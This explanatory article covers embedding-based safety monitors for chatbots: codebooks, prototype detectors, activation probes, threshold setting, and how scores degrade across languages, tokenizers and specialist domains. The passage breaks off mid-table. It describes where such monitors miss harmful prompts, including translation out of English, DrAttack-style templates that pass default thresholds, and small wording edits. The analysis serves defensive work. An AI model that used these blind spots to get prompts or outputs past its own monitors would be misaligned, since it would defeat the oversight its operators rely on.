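# How embedding-based safety monitors degrade across languages and specialist domains

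## What is an embedding-based safety monitor, and what does its threshold decide?

An embedding-based safety monitor detects harmful text using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Developers place such monitors in front of chatbots and other language models. When a user sends a prompt, the monitor converts it into an embedding, computes a score for how closely it resembles harmful text, and flags the prompt if the score reaches a fixed value, the threshold. A flag may block the prompt or only send it to a slower, more careful check.

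Developers usually choose the threshold on ordinary English prompts. But people also use the system in Arabic, or in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models, such as Yoruba or Khmer). They ask about drug doses and tax law, and paste in source code. If the same score means something different in those settings, a single threshold will miss harmful content in some and flag harmless content in others.

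### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "How do I open a lock without the key?" and "Ways to get past a padlock" share almost no words, yet a good embedding model gives them similar numbers. A common method is to split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), compute a list of numbers for each token, and average the lists. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses a small English model that produces 384 numbers per prompt. Larger models produce a thousand or more.

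Each list can serve as the coordinates of an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v, depends only on the angle between their arrows:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a sum of 24 and each have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. Most systems rescale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the similarity is just u · v.

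Nothing in this formula makes 0.7 or 0.8 mean "harmful". That link has to come from examples.

### Codebooks, prototypes and classifiers

The most direct design keeps a codebook, a stored set of embeddings of known harmful prompts, and looks for the nearest match. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, filled theirs with 13,811 English jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model give an answer that it was trained to refuse) in order to see whether the list would also catch attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. If f(x) is the embedding of a new prompt x and c is an entry in the codebook C, all of length 1, the score is

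s(x) = max over c in C of f(x) · c

and the monitor flags the prompt when s(x) is at or above the threshold. A single close match is enough. It follows that a new entry can raise the score of a prompt or leave it alone, but never lower it, and this holds for harmless prompts too. A codebook that grows while its threshold stays put will produce more false alarms.

A prototype detector replaces the long list with a few averages. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built one. They began with a general-purpose embedding model and trained it further on labelled pairs, so that harmful texts moved closer to one another and away from harmless ones. They then sorted the harmful examples into clusters, kept the centre of each cluster as a prototype, and did the same for the harmless examples. For a new text the detector measures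 the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest harmless one, d_b. The score is

p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

where T controls how sharply the score reacts. Only the difference between the two distances matters: a text equally far from both gets 0.5.

This worked well on English test sets. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When tuned separately to each dataset, the detector reached 0.986 on WildGuardMix and 0.990 on WildJailbreak, which both mix plain requests with disguised ones, and 0.877 on question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. When Qiu and Li tuned the detector on one dataset and tested it on another, also in English, the mean AUC over twelve such pairings fell to 0.769, and the detector flagged 33% of the harmless texts and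 missed 26% of the harmful ones.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a simpler rule, which scores a model's response by its similarity to the average safe response and uses no unsafe examples. On two human-labelled datasets, counting only prompts or pairs with both a safe and an unsafe response, the rule gave AUCs between 0.457 and 0.545. Scoring responses by their length did about as well or better. Scoring the same embeddings along the difference between the safe and unsafe averages raised the AUC to between 0.588 and 0.738.

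The algebra explains the failure. Write μ_s for the average safe embedding and μ_u for the average unsafe one. Under the simple rule, safe responses outscore unsafe ones on average by

(|μ_s|² − μ_s · μ_u) / |μ_s|

and nothing forces this to be positive. Safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a topic, so their averages lie close together, and the unsafe average may well reach further along the "safe" arrow than the safe average does. With the difference μ_s − μ_u as the yardstick, the gap becomes |μ_s − μ_u|², which can never be negative. Swap the roles and the same holds for closeness to a single average of harmful text. Kadadekar limits the finding to single averages, so it does not condemn codebooks, but a codebook too measures closeness to harmful text with nothing on the harmless side to compare against.

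The remaining design trains a small classifier on labelled embeddings. In its simplest form, logistic regression, the classifier learns one weight for each number in the embedding. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Ahmed and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier this way, and the best one caught 95.9% of harmful prompts on test data similar to its training data.

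A classifier can work without a separate embedding model by using a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A small classifier that takes activations as input is called a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work contributed to monitors that Google now runs on its Gemini models. A very simple probe needs only a harmfulness direction, which is a direction in the activations along which harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found such directions in twelve small models using 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts. One method was to subtract the average activations for harmless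 prompts from the average for harmful ones, the same calculation that fixed Kadadekar's prototype.

Some monitors combine these designs. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores the activations of known attacks and harmless inputs, and scores a new input by the share of attacks among its nearest neighbours. OMNIGUARD trains its classifier on activations that align across languages.

### Cheap, fast and easy to update

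The main alternative to an embedding-based monitor is a guard model, a language model or classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Guard models with billions of parameters are slower. Ahmed and colleagues measured about 38 milliseconds per prompt for the fastest version of their embedding-based monitor, or roughly 55 with system overheads, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2. Nearly all of the monitor's time is spent computing the embedding.

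Probes need even less computation, because the language model already computes its activations when it answers. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor, with comparable or lower error. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 5,377 parameters outperformed three commercial language models on a standard safety test, although all three were small and are now well out of date. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models with a small fraction of the computation.

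A codebook is also easy to update. When a new attack appears, the operator embeds it and adds it to the list, with no retraining. Since a small embedding model runs on local hardware, a hospital or a bank can screen prompts without sending them to an outside company. Ahmed and colleagues name healthcare, finance and legal services as natural customers for that reason. These are also fields whose harmless text looks least like the everyday prompts developers use to set thresholds.

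Companies often use a cheap embedding-based monitor as a first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computing bill, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the operator can set a lower threshold. But a harmful prompt that scores below the threshold in the first stage never reaches the second.

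### Recall, false positives and the 1% threshold

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so whoever sets it decides how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more harmful texts.

A developer can set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using only harmless texts. The developer scores 1,000 of them and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that ten of the thousand reach it. That threshold also determines recall, which the developer then measures by scoring harmful examples. Alanova and colleagues describe the task as finding the highest recall that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, which is equivalent.

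The threshold therefore depends on only ten prompts out of a thousand. Chance alone can put the true false positive rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%, even if future prompts come from the same population. If they come from a different one, the 1% figure no longer guarantees anything about the false positive rate. Azov and colleagues, who chose thresholds that flagged no more than 0.1% of their harmless validation data, warn that this limit may not hold when the data change.

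According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), deployed classifiers often have to keep their false positive rate below 1%. The limit is strict because most users are harmless, and a monitor that wrongly flags one in twenty of them is disruptive. The logistic regression in Ahmed and colleagues' system had a false positive rate of 5.4% at its default threshold.

AUC is a poor guide to performance at such strict settings. It measures the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate across all thresholds, and false positive rates below 1% make up only a small part of that curve. Llorente-Saguer reports that a guard model with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Two ways of fitting a harmfulness direction had similar AUCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but their recall at that false positive rate was 80% and 71%.

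### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a monitor gives harmless English prompts an average score of 0.60 and harmful ones 0.80. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts reach is 0.786, which is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that score above the threshold, is 57%. The AUC is 0.96, which makes the monitor look much better than its recall at this threshold does.

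If the operator keeps 0.786 as a global threshold, meaning one threshold for every language and domain, two things could go wrong in other languages or domains.

| Invented case | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.786 | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Both means fall, old threshold | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.2% | 33% | 0.96 |
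| Both means fall, new threshold | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.736 | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Harmless mean rises, old threshold | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.786 | 4.5% | 57% | 0.91 |
| Harmless mean rises, new threshold | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.836 | 1% | 33% | 0.91 |

In one language, all scores fall by 0.05, perhaps because its sentences lie slightly further from an English codebook regardless of topic. Recall drops from 57% to 33%, but false positives also drop, to 0.2%, so nobody complains about false alarms. This is called a score shift because all scores move up or down together, while harmful and harmless texts stay as far apart as before. Lowering the threshold to 0.736 restores the English performance exactly.

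In a specialist field, only the harmless scores rise, by 0.05. For example, pharmacists' questions about lethal doses share a topic with requests for help with poisoning. The old threshold now flags 4.5% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.836 brings this back to 1%, but recall falls to 33%. This is a loss of separation, in which the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap more and no threshold works as well as before. Fixing it requires a better score, from different embeddings, a different reference set or a retrained classifier.

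An AUC computed within a single language stays the same when all scores in that language shift equally, so a monitor can have the same AUC in twenty languages and still miss far more harm in some of them if one threshold is used for all. The false positive rate alone can't reveal this problem either. If an operator sees fewer false alarms in a new language, the scores of harmful examples may also have fallen or may have stayed the same, and the operator needs labelled harmful examples to tell which.

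The remedy for a score shift is calibration, which means using labelled examples to set a threshold or rescale scores so that a score means what people take it to mean. Azov and colleagues report an example involving a change of model rather than language. When they applied their detector to a language model they had not used to choose its settings, its F1 score on text, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.62. Resetting only the threshold raised it to 0.79.

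The problem also occurs in English. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts in the style of DrAttack, a jailbreak method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. Their best classifier caught none of them at the default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. They also report that the lower threshold caused no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which nearly 5% of the same classifier's flags were false even at 0.25, so the misses at 0.25 are the more reliable finding.

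### When harm is rare

Even a threshold that works as intended produces mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If the invented English monitor screens a million prompts and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it flags 57% of the 1,000 harmful prompts (about 570) and 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones (9,990), so only about one flag in nineteen is correct.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of harmful prompts in the traffic, the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

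precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

For half of the flags to be correct at this recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. Real systems have similarly low flag rates. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the invented monitor's threshold rises to 0.847 and its recall falls to 28%.

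By the same arithmetic, the two failures look very different to the people who review flags. If a million prompts arrive in the specialist field, with the old threshold and the same share of harm, reviewers get 570 correct flags and some 44,000 false ones, and they will notice the excess of false flags. In the language where all scores fell, they get about 330 correct flags and 1,600 false ones. Precision rises from 5% to 17%, even though two thirds of the harmful prompts go unflagged.

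## Why does the same similarity score mean different things in different languages?

When a monitor compares a Russian prompt with a list of English attacks, the cosine similarity depends on the meaning of the texts, but also on the encoder (the model that turns text into embeddings), the language of each text, how much of that language was in the encoder's training data, and how the tokenizer splits the text. If the prompt was translated, the translation also affects the score. Some of these factors cause a score shift, while others cause a loss of separation.

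### Unrelated texts score high to begin with

Trained encoders place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts point in much the same direction and get a high cosine. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0. The typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√d in a space with d dimensions, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions.

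How high unrelated texts score depends on how the encoder was trained. Most encoders learn by contrast, with training that pulls matching texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The training formula divides each cosine by a constant, the temperature, before comparing them. With the E5 family's temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in cosine favours the right match by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Once the right match scores 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8, the training error is close to zero, so further training does little to lower the wrong scores.

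*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely an encoder's ranking of the pairs matches the human ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
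| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoders rank the pairs about equally well, with e5-base doing best, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 is strict with all-mpnet and passes nearly every pair with gte-base. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 with the first three encoders, but only about 0.2 with e5-base or gte-base.

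Tacheny's study compares encoders using only English text, so it shows how much a threshold's meaning depends on the encoder even within one language. The encoders disagreed mostly because their scores were on different scales. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted an increasing function that converts cosine similarities to human ratings without changing the order of the pairs. Before the conversion, precision at a threshold of 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% depending on the encoder; afterward, it ranged from 79% to 86%. The remaining differences came from pairs that the encoders order differently.

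Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured the cone in another way. They averaged the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences to get a mean vector μ. For embeddings e₁, e₂ and so on, all of length 1,

|μ|² = average of eᵢ · eⱼ over all pairs

so the squared length of the mean vector is the average cosine of two random sentences. Across 38 encoders the length ran from 0.19 to 0.86, which means that two random sentences score 0.04 on average with one encoder and 0.74 with another. Ren and colleagues went looking for encoders with long mean vectors, so their list doesn't show how common the high values are.

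Activations have the same problem, sometimes to a greater degree. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several models of the Qwen family. A monitor that compares such activations by cosine has to distinguish related from unrelated texts using mostly scores between 0.90 and 1. A linear probe is less affected, because an offset shared by all texts adds the same constant to every probe score, and the threshold can be set to account for it.

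The cone narrows the range of similarity scores, though by itself it doesn't favour any language. If unrelated texts already score 0.7, a drop of 0.05 is a sixth of the remaining range from 0.7 to 1.

### Embeddings also record the language

An embedding of a Chinese sentence contains information about both its meaning and its language. Two texts in the same language therefore get a somewhat higher similarity score, regardless of what they mean.

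Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, tested how large this effect can get. They prompted Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, to condense a sentence into one word, and used the activations at the last token as the embedding. Using 1,500 sentences with translations in 18 languages, they measured each sentence's cosine similarity to its translation and to an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer than the translation in 36.2% of comparisons. On average, the distance to a translation was 85.6% of the distance to an unrelated sentence. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English and was not trained to produce embeddings, so this result is probably near the bad end of the range.

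Even encoders built for many languages can strongly favor passages in the language of the question. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) pooled 488 passages, each in ten languages, and used multilingual-e5-large to search the pool with 900 Chinese questions. Each question's correct passage was in the pool ten times, once per language, but on average only 2.6 of those versions made the top 20. Another 17 results were irrelevant Chinese passages, and only 0.4 were irrelevant passages from the other nine languages combined. *Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval* (2025) found the same kind of bias in two other multilingual encoders, BGE-M3 and LaBSE.

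A simple model helps to see what this does to a monitor. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a meaning part m and a language part l, at right angles to each other, and that the language parts all have the same length. The similarity between a prompt x and an English codebook entry c is then

English prompt: m_x · m_c + |l_en|²

the same prompt in another language: m_x · m_c + l_en · l_other

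Translating a prompt out of English lowers its similarity score by |l_en|² − l_en · l_other, which is never negative. This amount doesn't depend on the prompt's topic, so translation into a given language shifts all scores equally.

Adding translated attacks to the codebook restores the lost similarity, but it also raises the scores of harmless prompts in the same languages. A Chinese question about cooking now scores higher because it shares a language with a Chinese attack. The search results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a shared language can outweigh a good deal of meaning. Real embeddings follow the model only roughly, and removing the language part from them is harder than giving it a separate letter in the model. The model also assumes that m stays the same when the language changes, which is doubtful for languages with little training data.

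### Unequal training data and unequal tokenizers

English dominates the text used to train most models and build their tokenizers. The usual way to build a tokenizer, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Frequent English words therefore become single tokens, while words in scripts that were rare in the data stay in pieces, sometimes smaller than one character.

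Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, counted the pieces. They took 997 English sentences with human translations and divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the original. These are their averages for three tokenizers from 2022 to 2024:

| Language | GPT-3.5/4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
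| Chinese (simplified) | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Hindi | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

The newest of the three tokenizers is much fairer, except to Shan. Script matters more than the number of speakers. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu do badly with most of the tokenizers despite having hundreds of millions of speakers, while Danish and Norwegian do well. Tamasheq, a Berber language, needs far fewer tokens for the same sentences in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script.

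A larger vocabulary doesn't always reduce the number of tokens per word. Many tokenizers first split text wherever a run of letters ends. Their rules don't count the vowel signs in the script used for Hindi and Nepali as letters, so they split words in the middle. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found that the Llama 3 tokenizer uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word and 1.24 per English word. Qwen2.5 has a larger vocabulary but uses 6.57 tokens per Nepali word.

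Low counts can be misleading too. In Churchill and Skiena's data, the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. They suggest that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. This is unlikely, because their own breakdown lists just ten characters in that vocabulary that take three bytes to store, as nearly all Chinese characters do. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* warns that a tokenizer looks efficient when it drops what it can't represent, which is a likelier explanation. A monitor with such a tokenizer would receive a food recipe and bomb-making instructions in Chinese as nearly the same string of "unknown" markers, so it would have little basis for telling them apart.

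Short of that extreme, if the encoder averages over tokens and most of them are fragments that mean little alone, the embedding may carry less of the text's meaning. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) provides indirect evidence from 30 languages. It studies a direction in a model's activations related to the model's role as an assistant, not to harm. The more tokens a language needed per character, the less its version of the direction resembled the English one (rank correlation −0.875). But a language's share of web text still predicted the resemblance after the analysis controlled for tokenization, so even a perfect tokenizer would leave a language with little training data at a disadvantage.

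Encoders also cut off text after a fixed number of tokens, which is 256 for LaBSE. With a tokenizer as uneven as Llama 3's, 256 tokens of Bengali hold only as much content as 44 tokens of English, and harmful content past the cutoff would not enter the embedding. The tokenizers in the table belong to language models, and multilingual encoders often have more even tokenizers, so an operator should count tokens for the encoder in use.

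### What a translation changes

Researchers often test a monitor in a new language by machine-translating English prompts. If the scores drop, either the encoder or the translation may be the cause.

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe an embedding-based monitor that the Singapore government uses for English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. They embedded sentences from a local safety test and language-model translations of them, then averaged the cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation. With BGE-M3, the average was 0.797 for Malay, 0.692 for Chinese and 0.641 for Tamil. Cohere's commercial encoder, embed-v4.0, gave 0.645, 0.661 and 0.351. With BGE-M3, a threshold of 0.65 would match the average Malay or Chinese translation to a known attack but miss the average Tamil one.

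Translation probably explains some of these gaps. Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini translate their training comments into Malay and Tamil, hoping to improve the monitor, but it got worse. On one Tamil test, the F1 score was 50.9% after training on the original Singaporean English alone and 23.1% after they added the translations. After reading the translated comments, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had either softened the toxic ones or misunderstood their context. This hypothesis rests only on a manual review, but it fits what is known about figurative language. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *G-IdiomAlign*, asked language models to pick the equivalent of an idiom from four options, one of which was a word-for-word translation. Choosing the literal translation was a dominant error, especially when the target was a low-resource language. A threat in slang could easily be translated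 into something harmless or meaningless.

Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large placed Malay and Tamil translations further from the English originals than BGE-M3 did, yet a classifier trained on its embeddings performed best, with an F1 score of 66.6% on Tamil against 51.0% for BGE-M3. A trained classifier can give weight to the numbers in an embedding that reflect harm and ignore those that reflect language, whereas a codebook with plain cosine similarity weights every number equally. Poor alignment between languages is therefore a bigger problem for a codebook than for a classifier.

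### Floors and ceilings

The causes so far combine into a different usable range for each pair of languages. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, measured these ranges because they wanted to compare step-by-step explanations that language models had written in seven languages. For each of the 21 pairs of languages they estimated a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from answers to different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosines between sentences and their translations. They then rescaled each raw cosine c:

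rescaled score = (c − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. A rescaled 0 means "as close as unrelated sentences" and a 1 means "as close as a good translation", whatever the pair.

With LaBSE encoding answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 and the ceilings from 0.912 to 0.968. A simplified example uses a raw cosine of 0.60 and applies the average ceiling of 0.944 to both ends of the floor range.

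Lowest floor: (0.60 − 0.157) / (0.944 − 0.157) = 0.56

Highest floor: (0.60 − 0.381) / (0.944 − 0.381) = 0.39

The same score of 0.60 is therefore more than halfway to a translation in one case and well short of halfway in the other. Where the floor is highest, a sentence needs a raw cosine of 0.70 to reach 0.56. An operator who uses 0.60 as the threshold everywhere applies a looser standard where the floor is high.

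The ceilings differ much less. Among pairs that include English, they range from 0.929 for Hindi to 0.962 for Spanish. This is partly because LaBSE is an encoder designed to match translations, and partly because the ceiling is a 90th percentile, which bad translations hardly affect. When Sun and colleagues swapped their translator for a model from another company, no ceiling moved by more than 0.013. This suggests that the choice of translator matters little for these seven languages, which all have plenty of text, but it is weak evidence about languages with less text, such as Yoruba.

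The floors also depended on subject. For university science problems, with the same languages and encoder, they were between 0.292 and 0.352, perhaps because worked solutions share formulas and units. A floor measured on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

Ye and colleagues had the same difficulty when matching idioms. Similarity scales differed substantially between language pairs, so they gave each pair its own cut-off. But they were comparing English dictionary definitions of the idioms, so the differences must come from what the definitions contain and how people wrote them, rather than from the language of the texts.

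None of these numbers can serve directly as a monitor's threshold, because a codebook score is a maximum and is therefore far higher than an average over random pairs. Rescaling also fixes only the two ends of the scale, and Sun and colleagues point out that a value in between, such as 0.5, need not mean the same in two language pairs. Margin scoring addresses the floor differently, by comparing a match with the text's other near neighbours.

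### How much of the offset belongs to the model

Ren and colleagues found evidence that the differences between languages are smaller than this suggests. They used multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a close relative of the encoder that Kim and colleagues tested, to embed 10,000 sentences from each of ten Wikipedia editions. The mean vector had a length of 0.849 for the English sentences and 0.843 for all ten languages pooled, and the angle between the two means was 13 degrees (cosine 0.973). They conclude that most of the offset comes from the model rather than the language.

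Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the language. When each English sentence was preceded by an instruction to classify the text, the mean vector turned by 30 degrees and its length grew to 0.926. This raised the average cosine of two random sentences from 0.72 to 0.86. Editing the instruction without resetting the threshold may harm the monitor more than a new language would.

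The same figures are still consistent with a language effect. The product μ₁ · μ₂ of two mean vectors is the average cosine between a random text from one group and a random text from the other. For English and the pool, it is 0.849 × 0.843 × 0.973, or about 0.70. A tenth of the pool is English, and the average cosine between random English texts is 0.72. Without that tenth, the average between English and the other nine languages is 0.69. A random sentence in one of those languages therefore scores about 0.03 lower against English text than a random English sentence does, although differences in what the Wikipedia editions write about may account for some of the gap.

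A gap of 0.03 is about a tenth of this encoder's whole range, since unrelated and identical texts score only 0.28 apart. This may be how a closely related encoder can fill the top 20 with irrelevant Chinese passages even though the languages share most of their offset. When all the scores lie close together, small differences determine how passages rank and which side of a threshold a prompt falls on.

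The 0.03 is also an average over nine languages, so it hides differences between them. The mean vector of language k can be written as μ + d_k, where μ is shared by all languages and d_k is specific to language k. The pooled mean is μ plus the average of the d_k, which largely cancel if they point in different directions. If five languages lost nothing against English and four lost 0.06 each, the pooled mean would look the same. The pooled mean's length barely changed as Ren and colleagues added languages one at a time, but that doesn't rule out such differences, since the tenth language makes up only a tenth of the average. All ten are major languages with large Wikipedias. Comparing separate mean vectors for Khmer or Yoruba with the English one would show whether the shared offset extends to languages with little training text.

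## What can embedding benchmarks and multilingual jailbreak tests tell us about monitors?

Researchers rarely publish a monitor's scores for each language. They far more often publish results from embedding benchmarks, which test how well encoders match, search and label texts in many languages, and from jailbreak tests, which count how often chatbots comply with harmful requests in those languages. Both are indirect evidence about monitors, because a monitor can fail even when its encoder does well on benchmarks, and it can catch prompts that a chatbot would have answered.

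### An African benchmark, by task and by language

In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) tested encoders on 38 datasets covering 59 languages. They extended MMTEB, a broad multilingual benchmark in which many tasks include few or no African languages. MMTEB had no African hate-speech data, and they added some in 14 languages.

AfriE5, which Uemura and colleagues made by training multilingual-e5-large-instruct further on African languages, had the highest average score, 62.4 out of 100. The original encoder averaged 61.3, and a commercial one from Google averaged 60.6. Size didn't help much. Encoders with seven or eight billion parameters averaged between 50 and 53, well below multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which has fewer than one billion.

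These averages combine tasks of very different difficulty. The best score was 85.8 for matching sentences with their translations, 77.5 for finding relevant documents, and only 50.0 for sorting texts by labels such as topic, sentiment and hate speech. A codebook of English attacks depends on matching translations, while a trained classifier depends more on sorting texts by label.

For nine of the languages, Uemura and colleagues report each task separately. These are the scores of multilingual-e5-large-instruct:

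| Language | Matching translations | Finding the right passage | Labelling hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 93.2 | 87.0 | 67.1 |
| Zulu | 92.7 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| Amharic | 92.6 | 81.1 | 50.8 |
| Xhosa | 92.6 | 77.6 | 40.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 92.1 | 76.9 | 54.9 |
| Igbo | 91.7 | 73.7 | 57.2 |
| Hausa | 91.5 | 77.5 | 43.0 |
| Oromo | 88.5 | 66.3 | 51.9 |
| Yoruba | 87.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 |

Languages with high scores for translation matching also tend to have high scores for passage search (rank correlation 0.92). Hate-speech scores have no obvious relation to either, and their rank correlation with translation matching is 0.04. Xhosa, for example, has nearly the best score for translation matching and the worst for hate-speech labelling. The data may explain some of this, because the translation test uses the same sentences in every language, whereas the hate-speech posts and the mix of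 labels may differ. Still, an operator would learn very little from an encoder's translation scores about how well it supports a classifier for harmful text.

The encoder mmBERT-base scored 1.8 on the main translation test for these nine languages, so it almost never found the right sentence. On hate speech it scored 48.2, only slightly below the 51.5 of multilingual-e5-large-instruct. It would be useless for a codebook that has to work across languages, but a hate speech classifier trained on its embeddings does about as well as most. All 16 encoders score between 45.4 and 55.0 on the hate speech task, so the task may be too hard, or its labels too noisy, to tell good encoders from bad ones.

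The extra training that produced AfriE5 had the same uneven effect. It improved passage search by 2.0 points and a test of logical relations between sentences by 4.5. Hate-speech labelling improved by 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.17 to +1.38.

### Telling a translation from a near miss

Translation matching is usually easy because the wrong answers are unrelated sentences. A monitor's task is harder because a harmful prompt and a harmless one may share a topic, a structure and most of their words.

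Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, built a test closer to this. They took German and French news sentences with their translations and had GPT-4 write four near misses for each, which look like the original but mean something else. In one, a party rejects its election programme instead of adopting it. An encoder succeeds if it places the source sentence closer to its true translation than to any of the four near misses. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

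| Encoder | True translation ranked first |
|---|---|
| LaBSE | 94.4% |
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base | 91.6% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 91.2% |
| gte-multilingual-base | 90.5% |
| multilingual-e5-base | 87.1% |

Even the best encoder ranked a sentence with a different meaning above the true translation in about one in eighteen cases. German and French have plenty of training text, and news is ordinary prose, so these figures are probably close to the best such encoders achieve.

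Michail and colleagues also looked at near misses that differ from the original by one word. Replacing a name lowered the similarity more than replacing any other kind of word, with every encoder and in both languages. This is awkward for a monitor, because changing the company name in a harmful request leaves it just as harmful, yet moves the score more than changing the verb, which may make the request innocent.

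The effect of a one-word change on similarity also depended on the language of the comparison sentence. Changes in similarity within one language had a correlation of 0.93 with changes across languages for paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base, but only 0.71 for multilingual-e5-large. Tests in English alone may therefore be a poor guide to which small edits will push a prompt in another language over the threshold.

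### Why a ranking can be right while a threshold fails

In a ranking test, the encoder competes only with itself on one sentence at a time. If s(x, c) is the similarity between a source sentence x and a candidate c, the test counts a success when

s(x, right answer) > s(x, wrong answer)

for every wrong answer. Adding the same amount b to both sides changes nothing. That amount can be different for every language, and even for every sentence, without affecting the result. A monitor with a global threshold t checks something else:

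s(x, c) + b ≥ t

Here b matters a great deal. Two invented sentences are enough to show it:

| | Similarity to true translation | Similarity to near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.82 | 0.79 |
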